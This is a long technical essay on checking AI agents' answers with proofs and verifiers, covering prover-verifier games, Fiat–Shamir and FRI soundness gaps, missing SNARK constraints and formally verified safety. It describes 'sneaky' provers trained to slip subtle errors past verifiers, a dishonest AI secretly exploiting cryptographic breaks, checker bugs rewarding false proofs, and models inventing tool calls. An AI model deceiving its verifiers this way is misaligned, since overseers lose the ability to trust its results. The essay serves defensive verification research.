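Verifier feedback has since become a common way to train large language models, under the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their method. But the reward often comes from comparing the model's answer with a stored solution. The model then learns to be right more often, but this doesn't help a user check the answer to a new question, which has no stored solution. Training against a proof assistant such as Lean avoids this problem, because the user can check the proof with the same kernel. Researchers have trained models to write proofs for Lean and for two older systems, Coq and Metamath. Such training also rewards a false proof if a bug in the checker lets it through, so the checker has to be as sound as the theory behind it.

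The 2024 method needs a separately trained model for each kind of question. General-purpose agents can now attempt many kinds of question given only a description of the protocol. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested ten models on 100 tasks with exact verifiers. In one type of task, the agent must prove that two networks have different structures. The verifier secretly picks one of them, shuffles its labels and asks the agent which one it was. If the structures are the same, the agent can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row is one in 8.4 million.

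OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed 62 tasks on average over three runs, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra completed 41. Sol completed 21 of the 40 tasks with several rounds of questions and 16 of the 24 that use the practical tools Lean, Dafny (which checks programs against specifications) or DRAT (a format for proofs that a logical formula has no solution). Many failures had little to do with mathematics. In the multi-round tasks, 44% of Sol's failures and 58% of Terra's involved mistakes in following the protocol or using the tools.

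These figures measure only completeness, since the claim in every task is true. They also don't predict success on ordinary work, because Shu and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one weaker model had failed. But an agent that fails four times in ten is still useful if the verifier is exact, because the user knows which answers to discard.

### Verifiers that learn

Nobody knows how to write an exact verifier for a legal contract or for most arguments in ordinary language. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game, in which the prover and the verifier are both neural networks. The prover argues for a particular answer whether or not it is right. The verifier tries to find the right answer, and it learns to do so from questions with known answers.

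The outcome depends on whether the prover or the verifier has to fix its strategy first. If the prover goes first, it can send the same message for true and false claims, so the verifier has to guess which are true. If the verifier goes first, the prover can search for false claims that the verifier would accept, so the verifier does best with a strategy that accepts no false claims.

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes OpenAI's test of a prover-verifier game on school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. One language model plays two provers, depending on its instructions. The "helpful" prover must write correct solutions that convince a much smaller verifier model, and the "sneaky" prover must write incorrect solutions that convince it. In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct from incorrect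 solutions written by earlier provers, and then both provers train against it.

In the most effective reward scheme, the system shifts the verifier's scores for each problem so that they average zero. If a solution then has a score of 2, the helpful prover gains 2 points when the solution is correct and loses 2 when it is wrong. The signs are reversed for the sneaky prover. Either prover loses one point for any solution with a below-average score.

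The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade rambled about the seller's motives. A later solution calculated the paint needed for 1,150 square feet at 400 square feet per gallon, and its only error was to give 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The other steps were correct given that figure, but the solution therefore rounded up to four gallons instead of three and charged two flatmates $100 each instead of $75.

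To test whether people benefit too, OpenAI had 75 contractors make 15,983 judgements of solutions, each within 45 seconds. A model trained only for correct answers solved the most problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and the contractors took longer to judge them and made more mistakes. When the model was trained with the game instead, the contractors became faster and more accurate from round to round. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions as well as those of the untrained starting model, which solved far fewer problems. The helpful prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

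The contractors also did worse on the sneaky prover's later solutions. This result comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it.

The tax may be avoidable. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) divides the work between a solver, trained only for correctness, and a translator, which turns the solution into a form the verifier can check. The paper reports no loss of accuracy. An agent could similarly reason in whatever way works best and write its proof afterwards.

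### Letting the verifier ask questions

OpenAI's verifier reads one solution and gives it a score. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, let the verifier learn what to ask as well. They compare several protocols, whose theoretical reach depends on who may speak to whom:

| Protocol | Provers | Exchange | What it can verify in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prover-verifier game | One | One message | NP |
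| Debate | Two, arguing opposite sides | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof | One | Several rounds | PSPACE |
| Neural interactive proof with two provers | Two, unable to communicate | Several rounds | Statements with exponentially long witnesses |

"Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games" proves that a prover and a verifier form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of a game. The verifier moves first in this game, and the scores depend on the worst possible input. Training usually improves the average score over a sample of inputs instead, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the equilibrium.

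In a small test, the models had to decide whether two networks of about ten nodes had the same structure. Only the single-prover interactive version did better than the verifier working alone, and its answers became nearly perfect. Interaction lets the verifier pick a node in one network and ask for its counterpart in the other.

In the second test, which was closer to real work, GPT-4o-mini was the verifier and judged whether Python programs met their specifications, with the stronger GPT-4o as the prover. Half the programs contained a planted bug, typically a change of about seven characters. All protocols helped somewhat, and the two interactive versions raised accuracy the most, by about 11%. The version with two provers also left the fewest programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. But debate did particularly well on that measure after a change in the training procedure,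 so the ranking depends on the training as well as the protocol.

*Trust but Verify* (2026) applies the same structure to difficult science questions without training. It uses ready-made models in both roles and chooses which answers to withhold based on the verifier's verdict.

### A theorem or a measurement

An exact verifier can be proved sound against every possible prover, but a learned verifier can only be tested against particular attacks. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards to attack their verifiers. After the first round, none of these provers managed within 8,000 training steps to fool a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's computing budget. Verifiers with a thousandth of the budget remained vulnerable until the fifth round. A longer or different attack might still succeed, and the researchers call their tests far from complete.

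More tests of the same kind don't solve this problem. If 3,000 random attacks all fail, one can be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand attacks of that kind would succeed. But a dishonest prover doesn't choose its attacks at random, and it needs only one that works. The verifier for common divisors doesn't need to be tested against dishonest provers, because no proof of a false claim exists.

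A learned verifier can also do well in tests by recognising a prover's style instead of its errors. This was possible in OpenAI's early training rounds, when a tiny classifier could tell the helpful and sneaky provers apart almost perfectly from superficial features of their writing. A verifier that relied on those features would have accepted wrong solutions written in the helpful prover's style. By the last round, the classifier did no better than chance.

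Under strong assumptions, a learned verifier can have provable guarantees. The method in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, one of which must be perfect. It discards every candidate that rejects a correct proof in the training data, then accepts a new proof only if all remaining candidates accept it. The perfect candidate is never discarded, so no faulty proof can pass. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) gives related guarantees for models that adapt to the verifier's earlier verdicts, including its mistakes.

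The first method rejects many correct proofs until training has removed the overly strict candidates, and the number of examples its guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Each possible setting of the verifier is a candidate, so a verifier with only 100 adjustable bits has about 10³⁰ of them, and a language model has billions of adjustable bits. For contracts, the engineer would also have to know that at least one candidate judges every clause correctly.

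## How a false claim can still pass

A false claim can pass an exact verifier if one of the soundness theorem's assumptions about mathematics or hash functions fails, if the equations for the computation are incomplete, or if the verifier program departs from the protocol in the theorem. Missing equations are the most common cause in the reported cases.

### When the program can predict the questions

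The security proof for the Fiat–Shamir method assumes that the hash function supplying the questions is random. But a real hash function is a short public program, so the computation being proved can run it too. In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov used this to prove false statements in a standard protocol that combines GKR with a commitment to the witness, whereas earlier counterexamples had all been protocols designed to fail.

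For any choice of hash function, the three researchers can construct a circuit with an accepted proof of a false output. The circuit contains a copy of the hash function, which it uses to compute the point the verifier will test. It then produces an output that differs from the claimed one but agrees with it at that point. The researchers also showed that for any circuit and any desired output, one can write a second circuit that computes the same function and "prove" that it gives the desired output. Whether a proof deserves trust can therefore depend on how the program is written, not just on what it computes. An agent that supplies both the simulator and the proof could exploit this, but if it has to use the engineer's own simulator, it would need to find such a weakness in a program that wasn't written to contain one.

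Opinions differ on how worrying this is. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) argues that idealised models of hash functions sometimes make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* predicts no practical break, because dozens of papers since 1986 have shown failures in odd circumstances and these circuits are still highly contrived. But it also says that a general security proof for the method is now out of reach.

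One defence is to allow only circuits with too few layers to compute the hash. This may be acceptable for a shallow calculation, but it rules out recursion, where the outer proof has to run the inner verifier, including its hash function.

Several real systems, including implementations of PLONK, have had a simpler flaw. They left the statement being proved out of the hash, so changing the statement didn't change the questions. A prover could then finish the proof first and look for a false statement that fit it. Hashing the program, the input and the claimed output along with the prover's messages fixes this and adds almost no computation.

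### The conjecture behind shorter FRI proofs

In each round, FRI folds the prover's table by adding one part to a random multiple of the other. This is safe only if bad tables rarely combine into a good one. For a small example in the field of 17 elements, call a table good if all its entries are equal. The table (0, 0, 1, 1) is half wrong. Adding z times the same table to it gives

(0, 0, 1 + z, 1 + z),

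which is good for z = 16 and still half wrong for the other 16 challenges. A proximity gap is a theorem that such lucky challenges are always rare, unless the tables were nearly good to begin with.

The number of queries FRI needs depends on how bad the tables must be for the theorem to apply. In the earlier FRI example, the proven chance of a bad table passing a query was about 1/2. Many developers assumed the true chance was close to 1/4, which halves the number of queries. zkSecurity describes this as working in a white zone, where proofs are shorter but nobody has shown the test is secure.

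On 5 November 2025, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) disproved the strongest form of the assumption, along with related conjectures behind the newer protocols DEEP-FRI and WHIR. Two days later, *On Proximity Gaps for Reed-Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) improved the proven bounds for standard FRI. LambdaClass explains this improvement in *A sharper look at FRI*.

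The table shows how the choice of bound affects the example from the section on SNARKs, a polynomial with 2²⁰ coefficients, at 8,000 bytes per query. The last two rows differ in whether a table of values may be close to several polynomials (list decoding) or only one (unique decoding).

| Basis for the setting | Chance that a bad table passes a query | Queries for an error of 2⁻¹²⁸ | Proof size |
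|---|---|---|---|
| The disproved conjecture | 1/4 | 64 | 0.5 MB |
| Proven bound, list decoding | About 1/2 | 128 | 1.0 MB |
| Proven bound, unique decoding | 5/8 | 189 | 1.5 MB |

Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, notes that many commentators were quick to call the results a huge blow for SNARKs. That seems exaggerated, because the conjecture failed near the 1/4 limit and some value between 1/4 and 1/2 may still be safe. The podcast Zero Knowledge describes a slight loss of conjectured security and discusses a $1 million prize for research on the question. *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (January 2026) proved the best possible gap for a related kind of code, so a protocol built on that code might get short proofs without relying on a conjecture.

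Users who don't want to wait can choose the proven bound. The Ethereum Foundation requires this, with deadlines for 100 and then 128 bits of proven security, where 128 bits means an error of 2⁻¹²⁸. The overhead is sometimes tiny. *FlashProve-Next* raised its queries from 100 to 128 to reach its security target with unique decoding. Checking a proof took 10.8 seconds instead of 10.7, proving took no longer, and the file stayed at 8 MiB because the format pads every proof to that size.

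### Equations that leave a value free

A SNARK proves only that some values satisfy the equations that encode the computation. If those equations also allow a wrong result, a prover can get that result accepted without breaking the cryptography.

Suppose the simulator computes an overload x for a scenario and a flag s, which should be 1 if x is 0 ("safe") and 0 otherwise. The prover supplies an extra number t as a hint, and two equations are enough:

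s = 1 − x·t
x·s = 0

Suppose the overload is 3 in the field of 101 elements. An honest prover supplies t = 34, because 3 · 34 = 102, which equals 1 in this field, and the first equation then gives s = 0. If the developer forgot the second equation, a dishonest prover can supply t = 0, which gives s = 1, and the overloaded scenario counts as safe. These values would violate the second equation, since 3 · 1 is not 0.

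Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the gap, because an honest prover always fills in the right value. The tester has to look for a second solution with the same inputs. The tool in *Efficient Branch-and-Bound Testing and Verification of zkVMs* (2026) does this for zkVMs by repeatedly narrowing the ranges of possible values. In its introductory example, the inputs 3 and 1 should give 4, but 7 also satisfies the equations.

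*SoK* (2024), a survey of security flaws in SNARK systems, counts 95 circuit flaws that affected soundness and four that affected completeness. Missing constraints were the most common kind. The survey mentions the pressure to make circuits efficient, and a developer who removes an equation to save proving time may remove a necessary one. These counts probably exaggerate how much more common soundness flaws are, though. A circuit that rejects honest proofs fails in normal use, so its developers may fix it before anyone reports it, while a missing constraint can go unnoticed for years.

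According to *zkFuzz* (2025), a missing constraint in zkSync, a system that bundles Ethereum transactions, would have let a malicious prover take funds worth $1.9 billion when the flaw was disclosed. *zkFuzz* also describes programs that stop with an error on certain inputs even though the equations have a solution for them. A prover who skips the normal program and solves the equations directly can then "prove" an output for a run that would have crashed. In the engineer's simulator, such an input might be a storm that its developers hadn't planned for.

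In a zkVM, a missing equation for one instruction affects every program that uses that instruction, but an expert has to check the equations only once for all of those programs. Axiom, the developer of OpenVM, has done this for two hash functions. Its *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* reports Lean proofs that the circuits are correct for all inputs and omit no necessary constraint. Testing could not establish this. Even a complete set of equations may specify too little, as the hollow weights in the section on neural networks show.

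### From the paper to the program

Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team proved in Lean that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. It also wrote a verifier in Lean and proved that the verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the proofs cover single requests, and the team has not yet formalised zero knowledge for batches.

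The Lean verifier is slow, so users are meant to run another one, written in C++. Help Net Security reports that the two agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always agree. A C++ verifier that skipped one check would still accept every honest proof, and the test proofs might not include a forgery that the skipped check would have caught. When a lot depends on a single reply, the client should run the Lean verifier too.

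Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system. Somebody has to compare them by hand, and the repository includes a visualiser to help. The prover isn't formally verified either. This matters less for soundness, because a faulty prover can't get a false claim past a sound verifier, but it could fail to produce valid proofs or leak information about the weights. Ticong adds that the repository is labelled an unmaintained research artifact, so a company that adopted FlashProve would have to find and fix later problems itself.

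The number of machine-checked theorems is a poor measure of how much of a system they cover. *FlashProve-Next* has 28 Lean modules with 696 declarations, but they don't prove that the circuit-building code matches the abstract equations or that the polynomial commitment is sound. They also don't prove the bounds on floating-point rounding, which the author only tested. The modules use Lean 4.29.1, one of the versions with the kernel bug that Trail of Bits found. Nothing suggests that these proofs exploit the bug, but it would be sensible to recheck them with a patched version.

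Mistakes in the definitions are harder to find than mistakes in the proofs. Succinct used Claude to formalise the security argument for VEIL, a method that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proofs. The argument is about 30 pages long, and no outside expert had reviewed it. Dalal reports in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that formalising it took one to two times as long as writing the paper, compared with the ten times that people often need. Formalising the argument in Lean exposed an error in the paper, which had claimed perfect secrecy for a protocol that offers only statistical secrecy.

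However, Lean couldn't check whether the definitions themselves matched what was intended. Claude had defined malicious provers that in later rounds lacked some of the information a real attacker would have by then. A soundness theorem about such provers can be true and machine-checked but still not apply to a prover that remembers earlier rounds. Succinct's staff caught this by comparing the definitions with the English text. Dalal now recommends writing the definitions by hand and leaving only the proofs to the model.

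A machine-checked theorem may also depend on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. The Ethereum Foundation examined Succinct's Lean proofs for the zkVM SP1 and found four explicit axioms. If an axiom is false, Lean may accept a false theorem whose proof uses it, so reviewers have to read the axioms as carefully as the theorems.

Developers are starting to share this work. *ArkLib* describes a Lean library with machine-checked proofs about sum-check, FRI and WHIR, and reference programs against which developers can test their own. zkSecurity presents a Lean version of a simplified soundness proof for FRI. These proofs cover protocols, and developers still have to connect them to production code. *Formally Verified Security for PQ-DAS / leanDA* states that its Lean proof concerns an abstract scheme and can't replace an audit of an implementation.

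### A prover that is better at mathematics than its checkers

Computational soundness assumes that the prover can't break the cryptography. The main evidence for this is that many experts have tried and failed, but this evidence is weaker when the prover is much better at mathematics than they are. Crites and Stewart published their counterexamples, so developers could adjust their settings. A dishonest AI system that discovered how to find hash collisions or forge KZG openings could keep the discovery secret and use it to prove false claims.

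No AI system is known to have broken a standard hash function, and there may be no way for even a strong prover to do so. But the engineer can't measure this risk as she can measure a soundness error, so it makes sense to ask what she would have to give up to rely less on the assumption that the hash function is secure.

The part of the risk that comes from computing power alone is easy to calculate. If one attempt at a Fiat–Shamir proof succeeds with probability at most 2^(−λ), then 2⁸⁰ attempts succeed with probability at most

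2⁸⁰ · 2^(−λ) = 2^(80−λ),

so they use up 80 bits of security. The next table applies this to the polynomial test in *FlashProve-Next*, where the proven chance that a bad table passes a query is 9/16. The system accepts proofs with as few as 72 queries. The last row is the number needed for 128 bits.

| Queries | Proven error per attempt | Proven limit after 2⁸⁰ attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | 2⁻⁶⁰ | None |
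| 100 | 2⁻⁸³ | 1 in 8 |
| 128 | 2⁻¹⁰⁶ | 1 in 67 million |
| 155 | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 1 in 280 trillion |

The first two settings may well be safer than this, but the argument depends on a list-decoding analysis that is unfinished for this system.

An allowance of 2⁸⁰ attempts is large but conceivable. The machines that secure Bitcoin together passed 10²¹ hashes per second in 2025, and at that rate 2⁸⁰ hashes take about 20 minutes. A real attacker would need far longer, because those machines can only compute Bitcoin's hashes and each attempt at a false proof takes more than one hash. The same effort hardly threatens a good 256-bit hash function, since the chance of a collision among 2⁸⁰ random outputs is about 2⁻⁹⁷.

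Larger margins also give some protection against new mathematics. If a prover found a method that reduced the number of steps in every attack to its square root, a system with 128 bits of security would be left with 64, which is too few, but one with 256 bits would still have 128. A larger margin wouldn't help against a method that makes forging easy however large the parameters are. In the FRI example, 256 bits require twice as many queries, with hashes and field elements twice as long, so the proof grows from about 1 MB to 4 MB. Arithmetic with larger numbers also slows the prover.

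Choosing older and simpler assumptions reduces that risk. Hash-based proofs need neither elliptic curves nor a secret setup. The choice of hash function also affects the risk. Many systems, including *FlashProve-Next*, use Poseidon2, whose simple algebra makes it easy to prove. But cryptographers have studied it for far less time than SHA-256, and a dishonest prover might find a new way to exploit that algebra. Ordinary processors compute SHA-256 quickly, but it takes on the order of a hundred times as many equations as Poseidon2 inside a proof, so recursion requires much more computation.

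The engineer doesn't have to assume anything about the prover's abilities if she uses a statistically sound protocol such as sum-check. But she has to exchange messages with the prover, keep her random choices unpredictable and have the whole input. The result also won't convince a regulator, who can't know that she chose her questions at random. GKR isn't an option for the storm simulations anyway, because their chains of steps are too long.

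She can get part of the benefit by sending the questions herself, as in Kilian's protocol, so that the agent can't retry in private. The commitment still relies on the hash function, and she must limit how many times the agent can start again.

A very capable prover may prefer to look for a missing constraint, an attack that works against any of these protocols. Axiom points out that AI models can now read large codebases and says this is changing how attackers work. Developers can use the same models to search for flaws before release, but they have to find every flaw, while the prover needs only one. If the verifier requires proofs from several independently written systems, as Gold proposes for Ethereum, the prover needs a flaw in each. With three systems of similar speed, proving takes about three times as much computation.

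## Checking a whole piece of an agent's work

The power company needs a cooling system for a large transformer and asks an agent for the cheapest one that keeps the oil below 105 °C. The agent simulates every combination of 100 radiator sizes, 100 pump speeds and 100 fan speeds, which is a million candidates at 100 seconds each on one processor core. It recommends candidate 618,204. The recommendation also relies on a mathematical lemma, a table of air temperatures from a weather service's website, and the agent's judgement that the neighbours can tolerate the fan noise. No single method can check all of this, so the engineer checks each claim separately.

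| Claim | Check | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The winner's cost and oil temperature are as stated | Rerun one simulation | 100 seconds | Whether the simulator matches a real transformer |
| No suitable candidate is cheaper | Proof of the whole search | 1.4 million core-hours at an overhead of 50 | Designs outside the million candidates |
| The lemma is true | Lean proof | Seconds for a short proof | Whether the simulator follows the rule in the lemma |
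| The table came from the weather service | Signature or notarised download | Milliseconds for a signature, longer with a notary | Whether the measurements are right |
| The noise is acceptable | A person's decision | One question | Whether the neighbours agree |

Rerunning the winner doesn't show whether any of the other 999,999 candidates is cheaper. A proof that none is would have to cover the entire search, which took 27,800 core-hours. Even with an overhead of 50, which is optimistic for a general program, generating that proof would take 1.39 million core-hours. A second agent could repeat the search with a fiftieth of that computation and, as in a refereed dispute, this works if at least one of the two agents is honest. If the second agent names a cheaper candidate, the engineer can confirm it with one run.

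She can also check the weaker claim that the winner is among the best 1% of candidates. She would rerun 459 candidates chosen at random, which takes 1.6 hours on her eight-core laptop. If more than 1% of all candidates were suitable and cheaper than the winner, the sample would include one with probability 99%. If it includes none, the claim is probably true, although the sample could have missed a few much cheaper designs.

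With the lemma, the agent doesn't have to simulate every possible year of weather. In simplified form, the simulator updates the oil temperature x every minute by the rule

x′ = a·x + b·q + d·w,

where q is the heat from the load, w is the air temperature, and a, b and d depend on the candidate. The lemma states that if a, b and d are not negative, a higher q or w can never lead to cooler oil later. To see why, compare two runs, one of which starts at least as hot and always has q and w at least as high. Each term on the right is then at least as large for that run, so its oil is at least as hot after every step. A single simulation with the highest load and air temperature on record for each hour of the year therefore covers every milder year.

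Lean can confirm this argument, but not that it applies to the candidates. If a fan speeds up when the load rises, more load can mean cooler oil, and the lemma fails. The fans here run at constant speed, and the search program can test the signs of a, b and d for each candidate.

The company's environmental officer may have to judge the noise of more candidates than the one the agent recommends. Suppose the agent rejected 400 cheaper candidates because it expected him to find them too loud. If it misjudged even one, the recommendation is wrong, so he would have to review all 400. It is easier for him to set a limit before the search, such as 40 decibels at the nearest house. The program can then compare numbers, although a decibel limit doesn't capture everything that keeps people awake.

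### Tying the parts together

Even if every part passes its own check, the recommendation can be false. The agent could present the signed weather table and then run the search with milder temperatures. To prevent this, each step must identify its inputs and outputs by their hashes:

1. Before the search, the engineer records the hashes of the simulator, the list of candidates, and the limits for temperature and noise.
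2. The agent supplies the signed weather table, which has hash h₁.
3. One proof shows that the table with hash h₁ gives a series of hottest hours with hash h₂.
4. Another proof shows that the recorded simulator, run on the recorded candidates with the series h₂, finds none within the limits that is cheaper than number 618,204.

The engineer checks both proofs and confirms that h₂ is the same in each. In this example she could also do step 3 herself, because the table is small.

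*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in general, such a combination is sound if the proof of each component is sound and the record linking them is consistent. The error probabilities add up, so a million proofs, each with an error probability of 2⁻¹²⁸, have a combined error probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁸. The assumptions also accumulate. If one part relies on a hash function and another on a chip manufacturer's key, an attacker who breaks either can forge the result.

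Many websites don't sign their tables. For those tables, the agent can use a web proof, in which it and a notary jointly operate the encrypted connection to the website. This prevents the agent from inventing the website's replies and the notary from reading them. The notary signs a commitment to the exchange, and the agent later opens the parts the engineer needs. The notaries that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves handled up to 64 kilobytes per connection in each direction, so a one-megabyte weather table would take at least 16 connections.

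In *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, Gopalakrishna (2026) considers the lack of a link between a proof and the source of its data a more serious limitation than the computation that proving requires.

The company also needs a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Each entry can include the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who kept a copy of the latest hash will notice. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose that before anyone acts on an answer, the company should log a commitment to the answer, its proof, the version of the checker and the time. Recording the version lets the company work out which proofs to recheck after a bug like the one in Lean's kernel.

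Sending work together with its proof goes back to proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee introduced in 1996. An operating system publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read only certain parts of memory. A stranger sends a program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The system works out from the program itself what the proof must show, so if someone alters the program on the way, either the proof no longer fits or the altered program is still safe. In Necula and Lee's tests with small network filters, checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, and the filters then ran without further safety checks. Such a proof covers every input the program might receive. The engineer could ask for one to show that the simulator's code follows the rule in the lemma.

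Proof-carrying data, which Alessandro Chiesa and Eran Tromer proposed in 2010, extends this to results that many parties contribute to. Each party checks the proofs that come with its inputs, then attaches to its output a new proof that covers its own step and all earlier ones. If a contractor prepared the weather series and the agent ran the search, a regulator would only have to check the agent's final proof. Recursion makes this possible without the proofs growing at every step.

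### When a proof saves work

Suppose a computation takes time T to run, its proof takes c·T to produce and v to check, and N people want to check the result. If they all rerun the computation, they spend N·T. With a proof, the total is c·T + N·v. The agent's original run takes T in both cases, so we can leave it out. The proof saves work when c·T + N·v is less than N·T, that is, when

N(T − v) > cT.

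For T = 100 s, v = 1 s and c = 50, this becomes 99N > 5,000, so the proof saves work if there are at least 51 checkers. If checking the proof took 50 seconds, at least 101 would be needed. If checking it takes as long as the computation, the proof never saves work. For a very long computation such as the search, v hardly matters, and N only has to exceed c.

N includes only people who would otherwise repeat the whole computation. If the regulator and the insurer both trust the engineer's rerun, N is 1.

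Some checkers can't run the computation because they lack the memory, the data or a model's secret weights. The comparison with N·T then doesn't apply, and a proof can be worthwhile for a single checker if the expected loss from a false result exceeds the proof's cost. At an assumed 3 cents per core-hour, proving the search costs about $42,000. If the engineer estimates a 1% chance of a false recommendation that would cost the company $5 million, the expected loss is $50,000, so the proof is worth buying if there is no other way to check.

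In this example, she could also repeat the search. Her laptop would need 145 days, but she could rent enough processors for about $830.

### Prototypes for agents

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, used the RISC Zero zkVM to build a system close to proof-carrying data. The first proof shows that the agent's operator passed a biometric check, and the second shows that the agent has its registered configuration. Each turn of the agent's work then adds a proof that also verifies all the earlier ones. The third turn took 15 milliseconds to run and 38 seconds to prove. Its proof takes 93 milliseconds to check, while rerunning all five steps would take only 73, so by the formula above the proof saves no work, however many checkers there are. The proof also grows by about 250 kilobytes per turn, and the turns are far too short to include a run of a large language model. The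 system's advantage is that the verifier never sees the operator's biometric data.

Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a trading agent that fetches market data through a proxy on trusted hardware, gets a decision from Claude Haiku 4.5 over a notarised connection, and submits the record with each trade. It doesn't prove the model's computation. A decision takes 5.8 seconds, or 4.2 if the proxy also handles the model's replies. Longer conversations slow the notary down, because every message repeats the earlier ones. In tests with five models, the 32nd message took about two to eight times as long as an ordinary call.

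The record shows that the agent's operator didn't alter the model's answer, but not that the trade was sensible. The engineer must still trust the model's provider to have run the right model. The operator can also reuse an old proof or publish only the decisions it likes.

Gopalakrishna's system lets one agent prove to another that a client's order is within a limit without revealing the amount. The prover commits to the amount, and the verifier turns this into a commitment to the limit minus the amount. The prover then shows that the difference is between 0 and 2³² − 1, which is impossible if the order is over the limit. Proving this takes 6.2 milliseconds, and checking the proof takes 1 millisecond. Agents can't define the rules themselves, since a compromised agent could set a limit that no order exceeds. Gopalakrishna proposes having trusted hardware read the amount to link it to the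 company's records, but has tested this only with a simulated authority in place of the manufacturer's.

Signed receipts are much simpler. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), each tool call produces a signed receipt, and comparing the model's claims with the receipts exposes calls it made up and results it misquoted. The signer and the checker share the secret key used for signing, so the receipts protect against a model's inventions but not against an operator who holds the key.

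### Requiring a proof before anyone acts

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that machines act only when given a proof that the action meets a formal specification. A DNA synthesiser would need such a proof to start, a drone to fly and a data-centre chip to run a program. AI systems could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker. People would write the specifications with AI assistance. The checker for the proof system Metamath has only 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof.

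Tegmark and Omohundro use a theorem of Kurt Gödel to argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. But a proof that exists may be far too long to find or check. Current agents also miss many proofs they could have supplied. In the tests by Shu and colleagues, a strict rule would have blocked an average of 11 of the 36 true claims for which GPT-5.6 Sol had to supply a certificate.

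*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a general design with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI system's outputs against both. Critics object that the model and the specification are the hard part. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson points out that engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's onboard software was free of certain bugs before it landed on Mars, but by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions. He also argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require a complete definition of harm and then a model of the human body. For comparison, a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

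The transformer has the same problem on a smaller scale. The company originally asked only for low cost and cool oil, so a design with unbearably loud fans would have met the specification, and the proof would still have been valid.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a specification doesn't have to capture everything people want. It can forbid particular states, such as oil above 105 °C. Or it can require only that a simple backup controller can still make the system safe, for example by disconnecting the load before the oil overheats. In that case, one has to verify the main controller only a few steps ahead. Other AI systems can search for gaps in the specification, and people can inspect and criticise it because it is written out in full.

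This answers much of the objection for machines whose dangerous states people can list. A synthesiser can refuse known pathogens without a model of the human body, though it might still make an unknown pathogen. The reply is much less convincing for an AI system that talks to people. One commenter asks how anyone would specify that a system must not exploit human psychology, and another calls the approach "vaporware" until somebody demonstrates it. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.
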